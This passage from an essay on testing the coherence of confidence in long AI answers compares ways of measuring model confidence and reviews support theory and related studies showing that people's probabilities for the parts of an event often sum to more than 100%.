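| Agreement, counting silence against the claim | 10.0 | 8.5 | 11.1 |
| Agreement, ignoring silent answers | 37.4 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| The model's own rating from 0 to 10 | 26.8 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Probability of "true", claim shown alone | 32.6 | 14.3 | 19.2 |
| Probability of "true", claim shown in context | 35.5 | 11.9 | 12.5 |

No source of confidence was best everywhere. For biographies, the gap for the model's own ratings fell from 26.8 to 10.6 points with the 70B version of Llama 3, while the gap for agreement stayed at 10.0. The sources also differed in where they placed the doubtful claims. Confidence from asking the model declined towards the end of an answer, whereas agreement was lowest in the middle, probably because openings and conclusions contain general statements that recur in every version. These are 2024 models, and current ones may have smaller gaps, but a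 checker still has to choose a source, and that choice can change the verdict.

Agreement has another weakness as a test of coherence. If every repeated report names exactly one principal cause, the shares for the different causes must add up to 100%. Counting causes would therefore give a coherent set even if every report stated the incoherent confidences 50%, 35%, 30% and 45%. If some reports take no position on whether there is a material defect, the shares for "a material defect" and "no material defect" will add up to less than 100%, and the checker will find a violation caused only by the missing answers.

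Agreement and token probability can also conflict. A model may give a different answer each time with high probability on every token, or repeat one answer whose tokens have low probability. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) tested three models on four sets of short questions, using the best-performing score of each kind. Only one of the two scores flagged the error in 21% to 42% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the questions. Both scores, and a second model acting as a judge, did little or no better than guessing on questions that nobody can answer, because the models tended to repeat the same made-up answer confidently. What caused the bridge collapse is a question of this kind.

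The evidence on stated numbers is mixed. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, especially on hard tasks, but fell short of it on the easiest ones. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), cites evidence that stated confidence can be more reliable than token probabilities once developers have trained a model on human ratings. A review by Steyvers and Peters, cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), found stated confidence less reliable than token probabilities.

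### Research on confidence in long answers

Most research on long answers aims to make the confidence in each claim match the truth, and the results depend on the questions. Abbasli and colleagues adjusted their scores using practice questions with known answers. For GPT-4o on trivia, their calibration error was 0.6 points, compared with 9.6 for a standard adjustment of whole-answer scores. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, their error was 41.2 points, compared with 11.8 for the standard method, because GPT-4o had stated the misconceptions confidently. They leave confidence in interdependent claims to future work, but a coherence check needs those claims.

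Graph methods use more of the information in repeated answers than simple agreement does. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes collecting every distinct claim from all the answers, linking each claim to every answer that supports it, and scoring the claim by its position in the resulting network. Simple agreement counts a claim's links. Closeness centrality measures how few steps separate the claim from everything else in the network, so a claim also scores higher when it appears in answers that share many other claims. In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024), closeness consistently beat earlier methods on two sets of factual questions. Closeness ranks claims well, but it isn't a probability, so the scores of a claim and its negation need not add up to 1. A checker would have to convert the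 scores to probabilities before testing them, and the conversion could introduce or remove a violation.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. To train such a model, the researchers sampled many answers to each question and had another model summarize them, turning the frequency of each claim into a phrase such as "I estimate a 30% chance". They trained Llama 2 7B to write such summaries, then rewarded it according to the probability that a simulated reader gave to the correct answer. The resulting model was much better calibrated than models trained only for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

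This definition can hide incoherence in the text. The reader's forecast is a probability distribution over the possible answers, so it adds up to 100% even when the confidences in the text are inconsistent. Someone who forecasts the cause of the collapse from the original bridge report must reconcile 35% and 30% with 50%, and the training reward depends only on the reconciled forecast.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to list its claims with a confidence for each before writing the answer. They first used pairs of lists with the same claims to train it to prefer the list with better confidences. They then rewarded true claims without letting this reward affect the confidences, because a model trained on both goals at once tends to become confident about everything. The share of true claims in biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. Calibration error fell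 from 16.2 to 13.6 points on one set of general questions but rose from 12.4 to 18.9 on the biographies.

Their system can also drop claims below a chosen confidence before it writes the final answer. In the bridge report, a 40% cutoff would remove the claims about the weld and the steel but keep the claims that there was a material defect (50%) and that there wasn't (45%). The report would have fewer doubtful claims, but a reader could no longer find its main inconsistency. A checker should therefore use the unfiltered list of claims.

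### Reading hedges as intervals

Since no single number is the right translation of "likely", it is fairer to give each word a range, such as 60% to 85% for "likely" and 10% to 35% for "unlikely". The answer is then coherent if at least one probability distribution puts every claim's probability inside its range, and the linear program from the previous section can search for one. A bettor must buy at the top of each range and sell at the bottom, so a sure profit is possible only if no such distribution exists.

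If the report calls a bad weld and poor steel each "likely" to be the principal cause, no probability distribution fits, because two rival causes can't both have a probability of 60%. The same is true if "likely" stands for any range that starts above 50%. If the report instead calls a material defect "likely" and each of the two specific causes "unlikely", the repaired report's 65%, 35% and 30% fit.

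What the checker can find depends on the range chosen for each word. If a bad weld counts as a material defect, "A material defect is possible, and a bad weld is likely" is incoherent when "possible" stops at 50%. But many writers use "possible" for anything they haven't ruled out, which could include a probability of 80%, and under that reading the two claims don't conflict. If "possible" can mean anything from 1% to 99%, though, a report that uses it everywhere will pass nearly every check.

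Ranges also let the same word stand for different probabilities in different places. Suppose the report calls a bad weld, poor steel and any other material defect each "unlikely", and also calls a material defect of any kind "unlikely". The range above allows this, for example with 10% for each part and 30% for the whole. If "unlikely" must mean the same number throughout, no number in the range works, because the number would have to equal three times itself. The program can impose this stricter rule by treating each word as one unknown. But people use the same hedge for somewhat different probabilities, so a reasonable compromise is to limit how far two uses of a word may differ.

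Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, to convert 11 expressions of probability into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times per expression. They compared the results with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but tended to give them higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people.

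The researchers also added up the average numbers for pairs of opposite words, such as "likely" and "unlikely". Each pair would total 100 if the two words divided the scale exactly. The table shows how far each pair fell short of 100.

| Pair of words | Shortfall for models | Shortfall for people |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | 0.07 | 2 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 4.26 | 7 |
| Improbable and probable | 8.75 | 16 |
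| Unlikely and likely | 4.29 | 15 |

A checker that replaces each hedge with its average can report false violations. "A material defect is likely" and "it is unlikely that there was no material defect" are a sensible pair of statements, but the models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96% and the human averages to 85%, when the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Ranges avoid this as long as they are wide enough to include a pair of numbers that adds up to 100%.

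In another test, the researchers gave each model a number and asked for a word that described it, then asked in a new conversation what number the word represented. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 points. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25, and four of the smaller models did worse. So even for the best model, a gap of a few points between two hedged claims is weak evidence of incoherence.

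Petridis and colleagues tested words without any surrounding claim, so the results may not hold for words used in a report. They cite Belem and colleagues, who found that models give the same expression a higher number when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. The checker should use ranges that fit the model's usage when testing the model, but the ranges people use when finding out whether readers will come away with conflicting beliefs.

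### Whether a model has credences

Saying that a model's credences are incoherent is a stronger claim than saying that its stated confidences are incoherent, because it also requires that the model has credences and that the checker measured them correctly.

Hofweber and colleagues propose a definition of credence that applies to any claim. It uses the probabilities of a model's possible replies to the question "Is it the case that…?" The credence is the total probability of replies that agree, such as "yes" and "indeed", divided by the total probability of replies that either agree or disagree. If a question about the weld gets 28% agreement, 52% disagreement and 20% for replies such as "I cannot determine this", the credence is 28/80, or 35%. The definition doesn't require the credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 100%, so a model can fail to meet that standard, and the failure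 counts against its rationality.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that current methods would measure such credences correctly. They object that formulas like Hofweber and colleagues' leave out "probably" and "perhaps" for no good reason, since these words express real attitudes towards a claim. But it is unclear how to combine, say, a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". They add that two questions with the same meaning can produce different probabilities, and that choosing one of these as the true measure is arbitrary.

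Hofweber and colleagues give a reason for leaving such words out. A phrase like "I am quite sure" describes the speaker's own confidence, and we should be able to ask whether that description matches the credence. We couldn't do so if the phrase had helped to define the credence. This is a good reason, but the resulting credence can be misleading. If a model answers "probably" 90% of the time, "yes" 2% and "no" 8%, leaving out "probably" gives a credence of only 20%, although the model nearly always leans towards the claim.

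Keeling and Street have separate objections to the other methods. When a model states a number, it picks that number at random from several it might have written, so one reply is a poor guide to a fixed credence. Repeating the question helps, but the frequencies of the answers then depend on settings the user chooses, such as temperature, which controls how strongly the sampling favours likelier tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model samples tokens with the probabilities it computed, while at 0.5 each token's chance is proportional to the square of that probability.

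Temperature alone can make a coherent set of confidences look incoherent. In the repaired bridge report, the confidences are 35% for a bad weld, 30% for poor steel, 0% for any other material defect and 35% for no material defect, which add up to 100%. If the model's probabilities of "yes" match these and a checker asks each question many times at a temperature of 0.5, "yes" will appear in about 22.5%, 15.5%, 0% and 22.5% of the replies, a total of only about 60%. The figure for "a material defect" rises from 65% to 77.5%, but it and the 22.5% for no material defect still add up to 100%, so checking only that pair would not reveal the distortion. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary setting is a temperature of 1, with no restriction on which tokens the model may choose. Even then, they see no established reason why the frequencies should reflect credences.

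Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, instead propose four standards for treating a model's internal state as a belief. The state should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to get right, roughly coherent, uniform across subjects, and in use, meaning that it helps to guide what the model writes. Each standard is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell had trained a program called a probe to detect whether a sentence was true from a model's internal activity. The probe was more than 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", because it had learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

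Herrmann and Levinstein also answer the view that a model trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but they track truth because it is useful. A model might likewise track truth because it helps predict text. Hofweber and colleagues would accept that such a model can represent the world, but they deny that these representations are beliefs. On their view, a belief is defective if it is false, but the model's representations can be false without being defective, as long as they predict the text well. The two sides disagree about what makes something a belief, and measuring the model's accuracy can't settle that.

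If coherence is one of the standards for belief, small violations may reveal imperfect credences, but wildly incoherent numbers may mean that the checker hasn't found any credences at all. It would also be circular for a researcher to try several measures, keep the most coherent one, and then cite its coherence as evidence about the model. The researcher has to choose the measure for other reasons, such as its accuracy or its ability to predict what the model does.

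In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes to estimate probabilities in 12 models, both for individual statements and for conditional ones of the form "Given x, P". For each pair of statements, they calculated how much the estimates would have to change to become coherent. Exact coherence was uncommon, but the median change needed was only 0.015 to 0.062 across three subjects. This suggests that the models' internal states are fairly orderly. But the researchers trained their probes on statements with consistent labels for true, false and neither, so some of that order may come from the probes rather than the models.

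A real violation can also have causes other than faulty reasoning, such as contradictions in the model's training text. Hofweber and colleagues trained a new model on text whose incoherence they controlled, and its probabilities appeared to follow the amount of incoherence in the text. Nobody can run that experiment on a commercial model whose training text is already fixed, but a checker can measure the same claims in several ways, as Matta and colleagues do when they compare estimators. If the bridge report's excess disappears when the question is reworded or the temperature changes, it probably came from the measurement, whereas an excess that remains is stronger evidence of a problem in the model.

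We can also check a model's stated probabilities against its decisions. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* compares the probabilities that leading models state in medical diagnosis problems with the actions they choose, and gives conditions under which those probabilities cannot be the actual beliefs of any rational agent. For example, a model might advise closing a sister bridge when it puts the risk of a cracked weld at 20%, but advise leaving it open when it puts that risk at 40%, with the dangers and disruption unchanged. If those numbers were its credences, no consistent weighing of safety against disruption would justify both decisions. Either something other than those numbers guides the advice, or the model is choosing badly, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which.

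## Support theory: why describing an event in more detail makes it seem likelier

The bridge report's main fault is that its probabilities for the weld and the steel add up to more than its probability for the event they are parts of. Psychologists call this subadditivity. It is so common in people's judgments that psychologists developed support theory to explain it. If language models judge as people do, the theory predicts which claims in a long answer are likely to have inconsistent probabilities.

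In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an early demonstration that used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. They showed college students a tree for a car that won't start and asked how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw a tree without three of the named branches. Failures from those three then belonged under "all other problems", so these students' estimate for that branch should have been higher by the total that students with the full tree gave the missing branches.

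| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 professional mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience and did only a little better than the students. People assigned most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches they could still see. The first student group attributed 43.2% of failures to the battery, compared with 26.4% among students who saw the full tree. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of the original 1978 paper, also reports that a branch seemed more important when people saw it as two separate branches. Adding detail to branches without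 splitting them had only small effects.

Everyone had to make their estimates add up to 100, so each person's answers could be coherent. The inconsistency appears only when we compare the answers of people who saw different trees.

### Probabilities of descriptions

*Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, explains such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "A material defect" is a packed description, which names the event as a whole. "A bad weld, poor steel or another material defect" is an unpacked description of the same event, which lists its parts. The laws of probability require the same number for both, but under support theory people can assign them different numbers.

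Each description A has a support, s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Support can come from statistics, such as a homicide rate, from a mental shortcut, or from an argument. In *A Foundation for Support Theory Based on a Non-Boolean Event Space*, Narens quotes Tversky and Koehler's examples. People may judge whether Bill is an accountant by how well his personality fits the stereotype, or judge the risk of an oil spill by how easily they recall similar accidents. They may also argue that a guilty defendant would not have reported the crime.

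The theory's central assumption concerns the support of an event H with two parts, H₁ and H₂, that exclude each other:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

If H is death by homicide, its parts could be homicide by an acquaintance and homicide by a stranger. The first inequality means that a description listing both parts gets at least as much support as the word "homicide" alone. The list may remind people of cases they had overlooked, or draw their attention to cases they had already thought of. The second inequality means that when people judge the parts one at a time, the support for the parts adds up to at least as much as the support for the list. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) compares this to a coastline, which measures longer on a more detailed map.

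In the 1994 version, the support of the list equalled the sum of the supports of its parts. Rottenstreich and Tversky replaced that equality with an inequality in 1997, after finding cases where the list had less support than the sum. This matters when looking for incoherence, because a person who reads a full list of the parts can still give the whole event less support than the parts have in total, whereas the original theory predicted that the two would be equal.

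The evidence is better for one of the two inequalities than for the other. Narens describes the gap between the judged probability of a packed event and the sum of the separate judgments of its parts as large and robust, but finds much weaker evidence that listing the parts within a single question raises the judgment. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted this second effect in three problems and observed it in two, the homicide problem and one about a trial. In the trial problem, people judged "not guilty verdict or a hung jury" more likely than "the trial will not result in a guilty verdict", perhaps because they hadn't thought of a hung jury when it wasn't mentioned. Hadjichristidis and colleagues also found that listing untypical parts can lower the judgment.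 A reader checking a long answer should therefore expect more violations of the laws of probability where the parts of an event have their own confidences than where a single event is described at length.

The theory can reproduce the main fault in the bridge report. Suppose a bad weld has a support of 7, poor steel 6, other material defects 0, and no material defect 10. If the packed description "a material defect" has a support of only 10, instead of 7 + 6 = 13, it gets a probability of 10/(10 + 10), or 50%. The alternative to a bad weld, "not a bad weld", packs together poor steel and no material defect. If it has a support of 13, instead of 6 + 10 = 16, a bad weld gets 7/(7 + 13), or 35%. Similarly, if "not poor steel" has a support of 14, instead of 7 + 10 = 17, poor steel gets 6/(6 + 14), or 30%. The two defects then total 65%, more than the 50% for a material defect of any kind.

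Each packed description has lost three units of support. Without that loss, the weld would get 7/23, poor steel 6/23 and a material defect 13/23, or about 57%, which are coherent probabilities. But anyone can choose supports to fit three numbers, so the fit doesn't show how a model arrived at them.

Support theory cannot reproduce the report's other fault, the 50% for a material defect and 45% for no material defect, whatever supports it assigns. The judged probability of A against B is A's support divided by the total support for A and B, and that of B against A is B's support divided by the same total, so the two always sum to 100%. The theory therefore predicts that people will be coherent about two complementary descriptions even when they are badly incoherent about three or more.

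### How "everything else" loses support

Someone who judges a single hypothesis has to weigh it against all its rivals combined, which are called the residual. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the example of predicting which of five nominated films will win an Oscar. To judge one film's chances, a person compares it with "not this film", which groups the other four together. Those four then get less total support than if the person had considered each separately.

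With four possible causes A, B, C and D, we can write the support of the residual as

s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D)),

where the discount weight w lies between 0 and 1. Suppose all four have the same support, s, and w is 0.5. The residual then has a support of 1.5s, and each cause gets s/(s + 1.5s), or 40%. The four confidences add up to 160%, which gives a bettor a sure profit of 0.15 per unit staked.

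For n equally supported causes, the total is n/(1 + w(n − 1)). If w stays at 0.5, the total is 150% for three causes, 160% for four and 182% for ten, and it approaches 200% as the list grows. With only two causes, the residual contains just one cause and there is nothing to pack, so w is 1 and the total is 100%.

Brenner and Koehler point out that when people compare one single hypothesis with another, the two judgments typically add up to about 100%. This is evidence against the idea that people simply favour whatever hypothesis the question names, since that bias would push the total higher.

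### Physicians, attorneys and traders

Redelmeier and colleagues tested the theory on physicians and medical students. In one study, 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old actress with 12 hours of pain in the lower right abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All of them knew that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%.

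"None of the above" on the short list covers the same conditions as the last four entries on the long list, but doctors gave it 50% on average and gave those four entries 69% in total. They gave gastroenteritis 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one, so their estimate for one disease depended heavily on whether the others were named.

In another study, which used no list, 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average probabilities were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%, with a 95% confidence interval from 134% to 194%. Forgetfulness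 is an unlikely explanation, because no physician needs a reminder that a patient might live for five years. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the excess to attention, since each question highlighted one stretch of time.

Each physician in Tel Aviv gave only one number, so none visibly contradicted themselves, but the total is still evidence about individuals. An average of coherent lists is also coherent. So if every physician would have answered all four questions coherently, the averages of the randomly assigned groups should have added up to about 100%.

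The researchers then gave the same patient's case to 149 medical students in Toronto, with only two possible outcomes. Half judged the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and the other half judged the probability that the patient would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99% (confidence interval 94% to 104%). This fits support theory, which predicts that the probabilities people give to two complementary descriptions will add up to 100%.

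Attorneys' probabilities also added up to nearly 100% for two outcomes but to much more for several. Narens describes a study by Fox and Birke in which 200 attorneys each judged one possible outcome of Paula Jones's lawsuit against President Clinton. The median was 20% for a judicial verdict and 75% for any other outcome, a total of 95%. When the researchers divided the other outcomes into four, the medians were 85% for a settlement, 25% for a dismissal, 19% for a withdrawal and 0% for a grant of immunity. Together with the 20% for a verdict, these add up to 149%.

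Medians are weaker evidence of incoherence than averages. Three coherent people could each give 50% to a different two of three possible outcomes, and the median for every outcome would be 50%, a total of 150%. But this cannot explain why the attorneys gave a settlement 85% and "an outcome other than a verdict" only 75%. A settlement is one of those outcomes, so coherent attorneys would never rate it as more likely, and their medians would keep the same order apart from chance differences between the groups. Fox, Rogers and Tversky found a similar pattern among professional options traders who judged Microsoft's future share price. Their probabilities for four price ranges covering every possibility added up to about 150%, compared with 98% for two ranges.

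How possibilities are described can also change what people decide to do. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with lupus who had come to hospital with a fever and a headache. Half the students read a version ending with a remark that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half read a version that also named four more serious conditions, such as bleeding around the brain. Sinusitis doesn't normally require a brain scan, and 20% of the students who read the short version recommended one, compared with 32% of those who read the longer list. Similarly, a council might order different inspections after a bridge report that lists only corrosion among many possible causes than after one that also names cracked welds and a weak foundation.

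### Does naming a possibility count as evidence?

These findings could reflect reasonable inference rather than error. People usually have a reason for asking about a possibility, so a physician asked about ectopic pregnancy may reasonably conclude that it isn't far-fetched. Naming the possibility would then give the physician information that justifies a different answer.

Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute to the effect but give three reasons why it can't be the whole explanation. First, the students' probabilities for survival and death did not add up to more than 100%, though they should have if being asked about an outcome made it seem likelier. Second, the physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, yet the probabilities they gave still totaled 164%. Third, the effect appears even when people know that the possibility was chosen at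 random. In one of Tversky and Koehler's problems, people took the last digit of their telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

The telephone problem is the most convincing of the three, because nobody can read a hint into their own telephone number. The evidence from complementary outcomes is less decisive, since asking whether a patient will survive also brings death to mind and so favours neither outcome. The reply is weakest for the study of brain scans, because those students had no reason to think the list was arbitrary. A student who sees bleeding around the brain on a doctor's list might sensibly want to rule it out.

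Even where hints don't explain the effect, we can't use support theory to determine which description produces the better estimate. Someone who gave "none of the above" 50% may have forgotten appendicitis, so the longer list probably helped. But in Tel Aviv, every group's estimate was higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Redelmeier and colleagues advise physicians to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, rather than comparing one specific diagnosis with all the others lumped together. For the bridge, that means comparing a bad weld with poor steel, a ship collision and a washed-out foundation, instead of with "some other cause".

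### Evidence that favours every suspect

In a good detective novel, every suspect looks more suspicious as the story goes on. If exactly one suspect is guilty, the reader's probabilities must still add up to 100%, so one can rise only if another falls. But support can rise for every suspect at once, because new evidence can strengthen the case against all of them. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) proposed in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* that when this happens, the total of people's probabilities rises too.

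A constant discount weight would not produce this effect. If all the supports double, the residual's support doubles as well, and every probability stays the same. Koehler and colleagues therefore suggested that people discount the residual more heavily when the hypothesis they are judging has strong support. If the case for a bad weld looks compelling, an engineer is less likely to think through the other causes one by one. The simplest version of this idea is a straight line:

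w = 1 − b × s(A), with b greater than zero.

Suppose four causes each have a support of 2 and b is 0.05. The weight is then 0.9, so the residual has a support of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Each cause gets a probability of 2/7.4, or 27%, and the total is 108%. If new evidence raises every support to 8, the weight falls to 0.6 and the residual has a support of 0.6 × 24 = 14.4. Each cause now gets 8/22.4, or about 36%, and the total is 143%. Coherent probabilities would have stayed at 25% each, because the evidence did not favour any cause over another.

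In their first experiment, 115 Stanford students and staff judged the probability that a student at another university had a particular major. They knew one course the student had taken and that the major was economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Each participant judged all 16 combinations of course and major. The researchers mixed up the questions and changed the students' names so that participants would not notice that the four answers for each course ought to add up to 100%. Another 46 students rated how closely each course was related to each major, from 0 to 10, and the researchers used these ratings as measures of support.

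| Course taken | Average relatedness to the four majors | Total probability of the four majors |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 7.3 | 218% |
| Western civilization | 6.5 | 196% |
| French literature | 2.8 | 161% |
| Modern physics | 2.0 | 142% |

The totals rise with the ratings, as the theory predicts. These participants judged every major, so the incoherence is in individuals' judgments, not only in group averages. Only 7 of the 115 participants had a total of 100% or less.

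With b at 0.107, the straight-line model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the average judgments, compared with 0.62 for a model with a constant weight. The average error fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 percentage points. The straight-line model's predictions are also too high at the top of the scale. For a student who took statistics, it predicts a probability of 87% for economics, but participants gave 66% on average. Above a rating of about 9.3, the weight would become negative, which makes no sense. The general idea that strong support for one hypothesis leads people to neglect its rivals is better supported than the assumption of a straight line.

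Koehler and colleagues checked whether the wording of the question was responsible. They asked some of a new group of 170 students for the percentage of social science students in a course who had each major, instead of the probability that one named student had it. The totals fell from 187% to 161% for statistics, and from 157% to 111% for French literature. Asking about the whole class brought the totals closer to 100%, but statistics, which suited all four majors, still had the higher total.

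Another experiment added evidence instead of replacing it. At first, participants knew only that a social science student called Greg had taken a course on logic, and the probabilities they gave the four majors added up to 148%. The total rose to 188% when they learned about more of Greg's courses, jobs and interests, each of which pointed to a different major. Every added detail made the description less probable for a student of any major, since fewer students would match all of it. So people don't judge how strongly a description supports a hypothesis simply by how probable that description would be if the hypothesis were true.

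A smaller group in the same experiment saw the rival majors listed, as in "economics rather than political science, psychology, or sociology". Their totals ranged from 127% to 159%. The 1994 version of the theory predicts a total of 100% for such questions, because the support for a full list of rivals should equal the sum of the support for each rival. These results therefore favour the 1997 revision. They also suggest that naming the alternatives reduces incoherence but doesn't remove it.

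The detective story gave similar results. As participants learned more about four suspects in an embezzlement case, the total probability of guilt rose from 167% to 194%. In a murder case adapted from a P. D. James novel, it rose from 143% to 181%, even though one suspect gained an alibi and was judged less likely to be guilty. Here the straight-line model had no lower average error than a constant weight. Koehler and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Robinson and Hastie, in which each participant judged all the suspects. The totals were roughly 150% with no incriminating clues, 250% with two and 430% with four. Participants tended to raise the probability of the suspect a clue pointed to and leave the others unchanged.

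More evidence raises the total only when it lends some support to several of the rival answers. Peterson and Pitz asked people how many games a baseball team would win in a season, using one, two or three statistics about the team. The probabilities people gave to three ranges of wins added up to 126%, 161% and 186% respectively, but the total rose only when the statistics pointed in different directions, such as good batting and poor pitching.

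Koehler and colleagues tentatively suggest why people underestimate the support for the other suspects. People may form a single composite picture of "someone else did it" and compare the evidence with that picture, instead of with each of the other suspects. Suppose a burglar had a key to a shop and all five suspects are employees with keys. Having a key fits both the suspect being judged and the composite picture, so it seems to support both equally. But it supports each of the four others as much as it supports the first, so it should count four times as much for "someone else". A clue that fits only one of the others, such as being left-handed, may not be part of the composite picture at all.

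## Rival explanations and what each predicts for an AI answer

Under support theory, spelling out an event can raise its judged probability or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Several experiments have found that spelling out an event sometimes does lower its judged probability. Other researchers have used noise, small samples or a limited search through memory to explain why the parts of an event often get too much probability in total. All these accounts predict this excess, but under different conditions, so they suggest different places to look for incoherence in a long AI answer.

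### When examples make an event seem less likely

In superadditivity, the parts of an event receive less total probability than the event itself, which is the opposite of the error in the bridge report. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, reported conditions under which people's probabilities for a full partition add up to less than 100%. They trace both kinds of error to the evidence people gather for each possibility. According to Hadjichristidis and colleagues, the shortfall appeared even with only two possibilities, when there was little evidence for either. Suppose one group of engineers estimates the probability that an obscure alloy melts at a higher temperature than another, and a second group estimates the probability that it melts at a lower one. If nobody can think of a reason to say yes, both groups might answer 40%, leaving 20 points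 unassigned (ignoring an exact tie). This contradicts support theory, which requires the probabilities of two complementary descriptions to total 100%.

Naming an unusual example can also lower the probability people assign to a whole category. Hadjichristidis and colleagues gave 162 students in Britain and the United States short descriptions of people and asked how likely various events were. One description was of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets, others how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third group saw horses in place of tarantulas. All three questions describe the same event. Two more groups spent a minute memorizing a list of words that included an example, then answered the question that didn't name one.

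| What the students saw | Average probability |
|---|---|
| The event with no example | 56.2% |
| A typical example in the question | 57.3% |
| An atypical example in the question | 44.6% |
| A typical example in a list to memorize | 55.1% |
| An atypical example in a list to memorize | 55.0% |

Including an atypical example in the question lowered the event's judged probability by almost 12 points, while a typical one made hardly any difference. Students who had only memorized "horses" answered like those who had not, so having the example in mind was not enough to cause the drop. Students also probably didn't think the question was about a narrower category, because every version stated the alternative, which in this case was that Sarah loves all pets. The averages cover only seven events, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

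Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that listing typical examples had no effect and listing atypical ones lowered the judged probability. They argue that people interpret a category narrowly. Someone who reads "a disease" thinks of typical diseases, but someone who reads "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" thinks mainly of those three. On this account, the listed examples replace the ones that would otherwise have come to mind, whereas support theory assumes that the listed examples are added to those. The judged probability falls if the replacements have less evidence behind them. It should rise if they are atypical but have more evidence behind them, and the experiments confirmed this too.

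The supports from the bridge example can reproduce a drop of this size. An engineer who is asked about "a material defect" might think of a bad weld (support 7) and poor steel (support 6), compare their total with no defect (support 10), and answer 13/23, or 57%. If the question is about "faulty paint or another material defect", the engineer might think of paint (support 1) instead of steel and answer 8/18, or 44%.

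*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, reports four experiments with 1,115 people in which varied examples led to higher probabilities than similar ones. One question asked whether an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", and a more varied version replaced Budapest and Prague with Marseilles and Helsinki. Varied examples may bring more of the category to mind. By the same logic, "a material defect" would seem less likely in a report that illustrates it with three kinds of weld fault than in one that mentions a weld, a girder and a bearing.

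Detail can also make an event seem less likely simply because a longer description is harder to take in, and people treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found in six studies that spelling out an event often made it seem less likely, especially when people would have thought of the details anyway. Naming the parts can therefore raise the judged probability by reminding people of something, or lower it by making the question harder to take in, depending on which effect is stronger.

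### Probability theory with a faulty memory

A quite different explanation starts from a person who follows the probability laws but makes random mistakes. Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, imagine someone who remembers many past episodes, each with a mark for whether a certain event occurred, and who estimates the event's probability by counting the marks. Each time the person reads a mark, there is a small chance d of misreading it, either way. If the event really occurred in a share p of the episodes, the correctly read marks contribute (1 − d)p to the estimate and the misread ones contribute d(1 − p). The average estimate is therefore

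(1 − 2d)p + d.

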